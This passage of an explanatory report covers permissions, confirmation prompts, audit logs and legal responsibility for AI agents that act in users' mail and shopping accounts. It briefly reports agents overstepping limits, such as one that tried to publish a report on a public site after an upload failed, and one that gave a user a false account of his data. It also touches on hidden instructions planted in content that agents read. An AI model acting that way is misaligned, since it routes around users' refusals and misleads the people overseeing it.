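| Legitimate tasks | No completion rate | About as many completed as without it | 71 of 100 without asking; all 100 when fully specified |
| Attacks | No blocking rate | Success reduced to 1.0% and 3.9% | All 634 off-task calls stopped |
| Delay or cost | Up to about 7% more time | No figure for delay | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |

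A check on each tool call could have stopped Mac's agent if nothing in his request called for a Slack post. But if he had asked it to send the executives a monthly audit, by which he meant the company's accounts, a rule that checked only the tool and the channel would still have allowed the post.

### Access that the agent acquires while working

An agent can also gain new access through a call it has permission to make. Suppose Ana's assistant signs up for a free translation service so that it can summarise messages in Portuguese. The assistant now has an account and a key that weren't on the list when she gave consent.

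Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order, payment and delivery all go as planned, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A spending limit wouldn't catch this. Even if the agent later got a refund, the credential might still work.

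One proposed solution is to quarantine each new resource the agent acquires. A separate program finds out from the provider what the resource can do. It checks this against the task's limits, taking into account what the agent has already acquired, before letting the agent use the resource. The agent receives only a reference to the credential.

In tests, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the results show that the system follows its rules but don't show whether the rules cover everything real agents might acquire. The system also depends on reliable information from the provider. If the translation service couldn't describe what its key allowed, the key would stay in quarantine and Ana would have to do without the translation.

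### How well do confirmation prompts work?

Many of these safeguards eventually rely on asking the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people answer. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

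Some participants decided on each action themselves, and others left the decisions to an AI model. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. The published figures imply that people who decided on each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, the AI model blocked about 54%, and people with advance rules blocked about 40%. The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set, and then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

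Repeated prompts can also cause *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The clearest measurement comes from a programming experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

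Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be with her mail. Yan's participants did much better, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, which described familiar actions in plain language. But Claude Code's ordinary users also approve 97% of its prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, but such a high rate suggests that many people approve them by reflex.

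People may also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. The prompts often showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

It therefore makes sense to save prompts for actions with serious consequences. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants considered the possible consequences of an action and whether they could undo it, as well as what type of action it was. Ana's assistant should probably ask before it:

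- emails someone she hasn't named;
- shares a file or invites an outsider to a meeting;
- permanently deletes anything;
- obtains a new permission or account.

It could read messages, apply labels and save drafts without asking, since these actions change nothing or are easy to undo.

A prompt should also give her enough information to decide. The mistake would have been obvious to Mac from "Post your personal bank balances to the executives?" but much harder to spot from "Allow access to Slack?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links an action to earlier steps, because actions that seem harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

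A refusal may not stop an agent, because agents often look for another way to finish a task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic checker blocked the attempt. If Ana refuses to let her assistant share a file, the refusal should also prevent it from emailing the contents.

### What people choose to permit

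In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States what data a hypothetical assistant could share to complete various tasks. Participants allowed too much sharing far more often than too little, and only 3% never allowed unnecessary sharing. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed some data, they allowed it to share that data 78% of the time.

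Their choices also depended on the subject. They gave permanent permission in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. For email at work, they chose "always share" 27.7% of the time, and in another 53.6% of decisions they agreed to share but wanted the assistant to ask again next time. This resembles the preference for "ask" in Yan's study, where asking didn't protect people very well.

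Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions. If Ana's assistant needed 20 such decisions a day, a system with 85.1% accuracy would get about three wrong.

The system predicts what Ana would allow rather than what the task requires, so even perfect predictions would reproduce people's habit of sharing too much. It could spare her many prompts, but it wouldn't necessarily bring her assistant closer to least privilege.

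### Do narrow permissions defeat the purpose of a general assistant?

People use a general assistant partly so that they don't have to plan its work, and any limit may stop it from doing something useful. If Ana's assistant can read only this week's mail, it can't answer "Have I forgotten to reply to anyone this year?" *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that flexibility makes agents valuable and tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

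This objection is strongest against fixed limits. Ana could approve access to a year's mail for that one question and then return to the weekly limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* similarly argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and that more consequential changes should be treated more strictly. Progent's results suggest that such limits need not greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes, but PAuth had to consult the user on 29 tasks, which shows that vague requests are harder to accommodate.

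Ana could also let the assistant read widely but restrict what else it can do. It needs broad access mainly to find things, while much of the irreversible harm comes from sending, sharing and deleting. With permission to search all her mail but not to send any, it could still answer most of her questions. Someone who stole its token could still read everything the assistant can, so this approach is safer if the token expires quickly.

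### What scopes can't control

As Mac's leak showed, a scope doesn't control what an agent does with data after reading it. Even if Ana's assistant had a token that could only read one week's mail for five minutes, it could still save the text, pass it to another agent or, if it had another way to send messages, copy her diagnosis into a note to her team.

Preventing this requires controls that follow the data, such as CaMeL's rules about who may receive it. Sharma and colleagues treat these controls as a separate layer that can work alongside their own. A company might also limit by contract what the assistant's vendor may store, but it would have to trust the vendor to comply.

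The mail service can also limit the data it hands over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this as part of least privilege and suggests removing sensitive details before the model receives the data. For example, a mail service could leave out password reset links and bank account numbers without making Ana's weekly summary much worse. The same filter would keep the assistant from finding an account number in her mail if she later asked for one.

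## Is the user's permission enough to let an agent in?

The user's permission often isn't enough. An employer that runs the account can forbid the connection, and the service that holds the data can refuse the agent or set conditions. In the United States, two courts have disagreed about whether a company breaks anti-hacking law when its agent works in a customer's account after the service has told it to stay out.

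### Consent from employees and administrators

When Ana accepts the permissions on Microsoft's consent screen, Microsoft records a grant for her alone. An administrator can instead approve the assistant with a single grant for the whole company, so her colleagues don't have to go through the consent screen.

Administrators also decide what employees may approve without them. In Microsoft 365, a company can let employees approve outside applications, let them approve only low-risk permissions for applications from publishers Microsoft has verified, or forbid them to approve any. It can also leave the choice to Microsoft, which tightened its setting in 2025. Under that setting, employees need an administrator's approval before an outside application can read all the files they can open. Microsoft announced a similar rule for mail later that year. Under that rule, Ana couldn't connect an outside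 assistant to her work mailbox by herself. Companies that had chosen a looser setting kept it.

Google Workspace lets administrators trust, limit or block each outside application. Google's long-standing default lets adult users connect any application that no administrator has reviewed. An employer that has never changed this setting has left the decision to its staff, perhaps without realising it.

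An employee can connect an assistant in about a minute without installing software, sharing a password or paying, so the finance department receives no invoice. Vercel, for example, had never bought the AI tool that one of its employees connected. The grant appears in a list that administrators can read, but someone has to check it and recognise the assistant's name.

Strict rules can cause problems too, because users may work around them. If an administrator takes two weeks to answer a request, Ana may use a browser agent instead, which needs no grant and never appears in the list. An employer that wants to control assistants probably has to offer an approved one and answer requests quickly.

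The employer still has a good claim to the final say over a work account. Ana's mailbox holds her colleagues' messages and her customers' contracts, and the company may have promised those customers to keep AI tools away from their documents. Ana can't release the company from that promise by approving an agent's access. She has no employer to consult about her personal account, but the service can still object.

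### Google's rules of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Google made its MCP servers for Workspace generally available. They cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. Google also introduced a command-line tool for agents that run on a developer's own machine (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Both came with new terms, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. Google emailed everyone with an active Workspace developer project, according to Lane's *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* (2026).

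Until now, an assistant could reach Gmail through the same programming interface as any other software. From 1 February 2027, a tool driven by an AI agent or model "must use a Google MCP", according to the clause quoted by Smith (2026) in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*. The clause doesn't mention the command-line tool, but gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*, counts it as a permitted route, which fits Google's announcement. Programs without AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the existing interface.

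The terms go well beyond the choice of route:

| Subject | What the terms provide | Effect on a Gmail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Developers may not disguise an agent, and a checkbox identifies an application as one | Google can treat it differently from an ordinary mail program |
| Use | It may process data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks" | It can't gather mail for purposes the user hasn't requested |
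| Retention | It must delete data when the user disconnects, and Google can limit indexes and profiles built from the data to 30 days | It may have to rebuild its memory of the inbox every month |
| Training | Developers may not train or test models on the data | The vendor can't use the user's mail to improve its model |
| Penalty | Google can restrict the tool or suspend the developer's account if an agent avoids the required route or disguises itself | It may stop working for everyone who uses it |

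Revoking a token doesn't delete the mail a vendor has already copied. The retention rules deal with those copies. But under these rules, Smith notes, an assistant that indexes an inbox to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or drop the feature.

Heavy users will also have to pay. *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives a price of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, starting on 1 April. If a vendor had 10,000 users and its assistant made 200 requests a day for each, the vendor would pay $200 to $1,000 a day, or about $0.60 to $3 per user each month. A company that charges $20 a month could absorb that, but a free service might not.

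### Can an agent still send email through Gmail?

When Smith examined the Gmail server on 26 November, an agent could use it to search and read mail, apply labels and create drafts. The agent couldn't send, reply to or forward mail, or revise a draft, so to correct its own draft it had to write another and leave the old one behind. Google listed tools for these tasks in its documentation but said they "require partner access and aren't generally available". Google changed its wording within days, so this account of what the public server can send may already be out of date.

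Other functions were missing too. The Gmail server couldn't download attachments, and the Drive server couldn't move, rename or share files, although Google's preview in May had described managing Drive permissions. If Ana's company used Gmail, her weekly summary would still work, but it would leave out anything in an attachment.

Leaving out the sending tool doesn't reduce what the assistant's token permits, though. Smith notes that the older interface will keep working for agents after February, though it will be slow and using it will breach the terms. If the token includes a scope for sending, a thief could presumably ignore the terms and use the token to send through that interface.

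### Google's reasons and the objections

Google argues that agents need different tools from ordinary software because nobody can predict which calls they will make. Its servers come with user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. They can also return summaries prepared inside Workspace instead of raw data, which should reduce the cost of running the agent and the amount of mail that leaves Google. In *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), two Google executives present the same changes as a way to give companies unified security controls.

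An assistant's vendor can forget to build a confirmation step or keep a log, but it can't easily remove one that Google runs. The declaration should also help administrators, who otherwise have to guess from an application's name whether it uses an AI model. But it relies on developers to declare their agents honestly, and those whose agents most need watching are the least likely to do so.

According to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*, business customers and developers complained that the rules could complicate building agents that use their Workspace data. Smith objects more sharply to the treatment of partners. Anthropic's connector for Claude advertises sending, replying and forwarding, which the public server lacked. A small developer whose users had granted the same scopes could only leave drafts, and Google hadn't said how a company becomes a partner.

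Google could have a good reason for the difference. It might have checked its partners' defences against prompt injection, or trust a large company to respond quickly to a breach. But unless Google publishes the conditions, no one can tell such a policy from favouritism. Google's own assistant, Gemini, also competes with the agents that now have to follow Google's rules. Parekh lists similar barriers at Amazon, Salesforce, United Airlines and the large banks, and regards Google's as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid.

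Google can enforce much of this without going to court. Its servers can reject a token, slow an application down or withhold a tool. Browser agents are harder for a service to control because their clicks look like the user's own, and the main legal dispute arose over this kind of agent.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their social networks in one place. In 2008, Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, and it used that access to send their friends promotional messages. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

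Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Power had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving its letter. The users' permission might have been enough at first, but it wasn't enough once Facebook had refused access.

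The court compared the case to someone borrowing a friend's jewellery from a bank's safe deposit box. The friend can lend him the key, but if he arrives with a shotgun, the bank can eject him and ban him from returning. He needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building. By this reasoning, if a mail service told an assistant's vendor to stop accessing it, Ana's consent wouldn't entitle the vendor to keep connecting from its servers.

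In this comparison, the bank's refusal looks obviously reasonable because the visitor has a gun. Facebook's objection to unwanted messages is also easy to sympathise with. It's less clear what should happen when the visitor is unarmed and the bank just prefers customers to come in person.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, Perplexity's browser, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law.

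Amazon argued that Perplexity was secretly entering customers' accounts against Amazon's express wishes, and called this "a textbook violation" (Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE (2026)). It compared its AI assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant did far more than display a page, and noted that Perplexity had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and advertising (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

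The rulings so far concern a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | District court | Ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon and destroy the Amazon data they had obtained |
| Mid-March | Ninth Circuit | Suspended the order during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order |
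| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's further challenge to the August ruling |

Judge Maxine Chesney based the March order on *Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by accessing Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop and by sending private user data to its own servers.

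The appeals court asked who had accessed Amazon in the first place. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key with which Perplexity then entered Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case turned on finding the right analogy (Stockopedia). In the end, the court relied on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps:

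1. The user tells the assistant what to find.
2. The browser, on the user's computer, requests the page from Amazon.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions about where to click.
5. The browser follows them and requests the next page.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The assistant was a tool, so the user was the person who accessed Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

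The judges also worried that, under Amazon's argument, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime by using an unwelcome assistant. The court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

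This reasoning avoids *Power Ventures* without overruling it. According to Ropes & Gray, the earlier court focused on authorisation and assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. If the user is the one accessing the service, a court doesn't have to decide whether the service's refusal outweighs the user's permission.

### What the Amazon ruling leaves open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for the assistant's actions, and they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

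Breaching those terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's argument under the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The ruling also offers little reassurance to vendors of assistants like Ana's, which runs on its vendor's server and contacts the mail service directly from there. A browser that runs on the vendor's computers instead of the user's, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, raises the same problem. Ropes & Gray warns that such designs "may yield a different result". If a user gives two assistants the same job on the same website, the law could therefore treat their makers differently because of where the browser runs, which few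 users would know.

The ruling may also leave users more exposed. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if they, rather than Perplexity, are accessing the site. Amazon could in theory take legal action against its own customers. It would have little commercial reason to do so, but it could close their accounts.

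The case has returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. The August ruling depended on those servers not contacting Amazon's store, so it would lose its factual basis if Amazon can show that they do.

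### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the previous evening. Customers who used it to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, and that Meta had declined.

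Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because Meta keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use but not see them. Both statements could be true, since Amazon objects to Meta holding the passwords at all, while Meta says only that the model can't read them. OAuth would avoid the dispute because Meta would hold a token that Amazon had issued and could revoke, rather than a password, but Amazon would first have to offer such tokens.

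By late November, Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal. In *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, Herrera (2026) identifies advertising and search as key issues. This suggests that Amazon is also protecting the income it earns when people look at its pages themselves. Its security concerns may still have been sincere, since the companies may have found those easier to settle.

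### Whose refusal should count?

The argument for the user is that an assistant does only what the user is already allowed to do. Ana can read her mail and buy a kettle, and nobody would expect her to ask Google or Amazon before having a human secretary do either for her. The Ninth Circuit's concern for consumer choice also supports this argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws.

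Unlike a secretary, who usually works for one employer, an AI assistant's vendor may hold access tokens for thousands of people. When attackers stole tokens from Drift, Google revoked them without waiting for each user to agree. Services need to be able to do this, and they couldn't if the user's permission were final.

The same power is dangerous when a competitor holds it. Google and Amazon both have their own assistants, and either could describe a rule that hurts a rival as a safety measure. It's easier to trust a requirement that applies to every agent, including the service's own, and that a small developer can meet. Rules that agents must identify themselves, delete data on request and confirm risky actions could pass that test. Reserving the send button for unnamed partners fails it unless Google publishes the criteria. Asking a rival to remove a store also fails it when the stated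 complaint is that the rival's agent won't identify itself.

Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant shows why even the most reasonable of these rules is hard to settle. A service can't protect accounts from agents it can't recognise, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Developers would have much less reason to hide their agents if services could refuse them only for published reasons that applied equally to everyone. Neither Google's terms, as Smith describes them, nor the August ruling limits services in this way.

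## Who is recorded and held responsible, and would an account of its own help?

When an agent uses Ana's access, the service may record only Ana, and the law will usually hold her or her employer responsible. Giving the agent its own account makes it clearer which software acted and can reduce what the agent is able to access. But if several teams share the agent, it can pass information from one team to another.

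### Two records of the same deletion

Suppose a contract disappears from Ana's mailbox at 2:14 on a Friday morning, and her company asks an investigator to find out why. The mail service might have recorded the deletion in either of these ways:

```
time:    2026-12-04 02:14:07
action:  delete message
item:    "Lisbon contract"
user:    ana
```

```
time:    2026-12-04 02:14:07
action:  delete message
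item:    "Lisbon contract"
user:    ana
agent:   mail-assistant
run:     7f3c
```

| Question | Entry that names only Ana | Entry that names Ana and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights allowed the deletion? | Ana's | Ana's |
| Did Ana delete the message by hand? | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| Did she ask the agent to delete it? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Did a hostile email cause it? | Unclear | Unclear |
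| Did a thief use a stolen token? | Unclear | Possibly, but only a token issued to this agent |

If the entry names only Ana, the investigator has little evidence beyond the time. Ana was probably asleep then, which suggests an agent or an intruder but doesn't show which. The longer entry lets the company suspend the assistant at once and search for everything else it deleted. That entry doesn't clear Ana, though, because she may have told the assistant on Thursday to remove old contracts.

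To settle that, the investigator needs the agent's own log of what Ana typed, which messages the model read and which tools it called. The run number in the longer entry lets the investigator match the two logs. The assistant's vendor usually holds the agent's log, and may have deleted it or may not want to show that its product was at fault.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a way that others can verify and nobody can alter, and how to tie each action to a person's approval so that neither side can plausibly deny its part. Intent is harder to log than actions, because a model asked afterwards why it deleted a message may give a wrong answer, just as Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that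 he couldn't restore his data. A log of the text the model received and the calls it made is better evidence than its explanation.

The paper is a draft that consists mostly of questions. NIST plans a practical guide that will start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It wants access systems to distinguish agents from people, and it wants logs to link each action to the agent that took it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk on NIST's next steps, says the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

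### What the logs and the recipients show

Microsoft's mailbox audit records have one field for the user and another for the application that made the request. If the agent has its own identity in Microsoft's directory, its token identifies the agent as well as the user, so a service can record both. Google Workspace's OAuth log lists the user, the application and its scopes. If a browser agent works in Ana's open session, the records in either system identify only her.

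Microsoft's standard plan keeps these audit records for 180 days, and Google keeps its OAuth log for about six months. If Ana doesn't look for the contract until July, the entry from December may be gone.

People who receive an agent's email usually learn less than the investigator does. When an assistant sends a message with Ana's token, it arrives from her address, under her name, and a copy goes into her Sent Items. Unless the developer adds a notice, the recipient has no indication that she didn't write it. Likewise, colleagues who read Mac's bank balances in Slack saw them in a post under Mac's name.

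Office software solved a similar problem for human assistants long ago. Outlook can show that Tom sent a message "on behalf of" Ana, and Gmail can show the address of the person who sent mail from someone else's account. An agent with its own mailbox could follow the same convention. Ana might prefer that it didn't, because people may take a message from software less seriously. But a supplier about to act on a promise has good reason to want to know whether a person made it.

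### Does an AI agent have legal authority?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes this, also from what the principal has said or done.

Suppose Ana asks a human assistant, Ben, to order brochures for no more than €5,000, and Ben accepts a quote for €8,000. He had no actual authority to accept it. But if Ana had told the printer that Ben handles all her orders, the printer could probably hold her company to the deal, and the company might have a claim against Ben.

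If an AI assistant accepts the same quote from Ana's address, no person fills Ben's role. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often cite, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a program isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone a duty. The email would therefore count as Ana's, much as if she had typed it. The €5,000 limit, which only the assistant saw, would probably not help her against the printer.

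Ana is an agent in the legal sense because she acts for her employer. If she has authority to buy printing, the contract binds the company, not her. The company may still discipline her for trusting the assistant with the purchase.

Under the instrument theory, Ana or her employer bears the risk. That seems fair in the ordinary case, because she chose to use the assistant and could have withheld permission to send. The alternative would let any buyer escape a bad deal by blaming the software, and the seller would have no way to check what the buyer had told it. The theory can still seem strained, because an AI assistant's work is mostly interpreting its user's wishes, which a fax machine doesn't do.

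The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it decided that Perplexity's assistant was a tool and that its users were the ones accessing Amazon. That reasoning helped Perplexity, and in a dispute over a mistaken order, it would tend to make the user responsible.

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot in a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's chatbot rather than a customer's, but few courts seem likely to accept such an argument from a company or a customer.

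### US rules on contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent took part, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the uniform act, a party can prove attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The printer could point out that the message came from Ana's account and that her company's systems had authenticated it.

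Either deletion entry from earlier would look much the same to the printer if it recorded an acceptance instead, because both name Ana as the user. An entry that also names the assistant wouldn't free her company from the contract. It could matter more in other circumstances:

- If the printer hid an instruction in its quote that made the assistant accept, it could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on the answer.
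- If a thief stole the assistant's token and placed the order, the company could argue that the act wasn't Ana's at all.
- If the assistant agreed to pay €80,000 for brochures worth €5,000, the printer should have noticed an obvious mistake, which can be a reason to cancel a contract.

The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes, but only those they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent that gave them no chance to correct the error. It would protect a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop, but it doesn't cover a mistake made by Ana's own assistant.

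The act's drafters assumed that electronic agents could do only what they were programmed to do. In their official comments, they acknowledged that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to adapt. Today's assistants fit that description, but the drafters gave courts little guidance on what should change.

### Data-protection duties

Contract law covers promises, but if Ana's assistant sends a colleague's medical note to the wrong person, data-protection law determines who is responsible. In Britain and the European Union, the *controller* is whoever decides why and how to use personal information, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's instructions.

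Ana's employer is normally the controller for her work mailbox. If the employer buys an assistant, the vendor is usually a processor for the mail it handles. The vendor becomes a controller if it uses the mail for its own purposes, such as improving its model. When Ana connects an assistant to her private mailbox, British law largely exempts her because she is using the information for personal purposes, but it doesn't exempt the vendor.

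These roles are less clear when Ana connects an assistant to her work account without permission, or when the assistant passes her mail to a travel agent run by another company. In its January 2026 report on agents, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the problem of assigning these roles among the new risks.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of that report, is firmer about the agents themselves. It concludes that an agent has no legal standing of its own and that an organisation stays responsible for personal information even if it blames the agent for a mistake. Organisations may not control everything an agent does, but they decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept. The ICO also thinks it would be wrong to leave all the responsibility with users, because ordinary people often lack the knowledge to set an agent's limits or correct it.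 It expects suppliers to make sure a system suits their customers before selling it.

The ICO also advises organisations not to give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This is the legal counterpart of least privilege. An employer that lets an assistant read 39,500 messages to summarise 60 would need to explain why narrower access would not work. It could reasonably say that the mail service offers no narrower scope, but that argument gets weaker as better tools appear.

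None of this is formal guidance yet. In *Next steps*, the ICO tells readers not to treat the January report as a statement of its expectations. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents. On 8 October, it opened a call for evidence for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and it will take that code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). On 13 November, the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

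The ICO's call for evidence indicates what the regulator may ask for. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests, which cover logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and reveal tampering, summaries that show users what an agent did and with whose data, and ways to keep one user's information away from another. The ICO also wants to know what developers should tell their customers about who the controller is. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

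### Where the user, employer and vendor may be liable

The table gives the likely starting point for some common mishaps. Contracts, local law and the facts could change any of these answers.

| What happened | User | Employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a supplier's quote from a work address | Rarely liable to the supplier, but may face discipline | The contract probably binds it | Liable only as its contract with the employer provides |
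| The agent sends a colleague's medical details to the wrong team | Unlikely to face the regulator | Answers as controller | Answers if it ignored instructions or failed in its own duties |
| A thief steals tokens from the vendor | Little or none | May have to notify the regulator and the people affected | Must tell the employer promptly and answer for poor security |
| The agent orders the wrong goods from a private account | Probably has to pay, subject to any right to return them | None | Depends on its terms and on consumer law |
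| The agent deletes the user's private photographs | Bears the loss at first | None | May have to compensate the user if the product was defective |

Vendors often limit their liability by contract, so an employer that pays €20 a month for an assistant may recover very little of a large loss. Legislators can restrict such terms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and can make a manufacturer pay for destroyed data without proof of negligence. It covers private photographs but not data used for work, so it wouldn't help Ana's employer recover the cost of the Lisbon contract.

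### Giving the agent its own account

An employer might hope to simplify all this by giving the agent its own name and mailbox, like a new member of staff. Both large office suites have begun to offer this. Microsoft opened a preview of agents with their own user accounts in May 2026, as part of Agent 365. In October, Google announced its Gemini agent, which will have its own Gmail account (Hale, 2026, *Google reveals Gemini Agents*).

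The Gemini agent carries out multi-step tasks across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. Google was offering it only to business customers in a private preview (Sood, 2026, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*). The head of Google Cloud describes it as "a single, universal agent for work" that also operates inside Gmail, Drive and Calendar, with the same memory everywhere (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*). That is convenient for one person, but if a team shared the memory, the agent could reveal something from one member's mail in its reply to another.

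In Microsoft's system, an administrator has to deliberately create an agent's user account and tie it permanently to one agent identity. The account starts with roughly the rights of a guest, but it can join *dynamic groups*, which add members automatically according to a rule. If a rule admits every account in the sales department, the agent could gain access to the department's files without anyone deciding to share them with it.

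The tokens for the agent's account also carry the label "user", because some services accept no other label. A careful investigator can recognise the account by its identifier, but a log that shows only the type of account would make the agent look like an employee.

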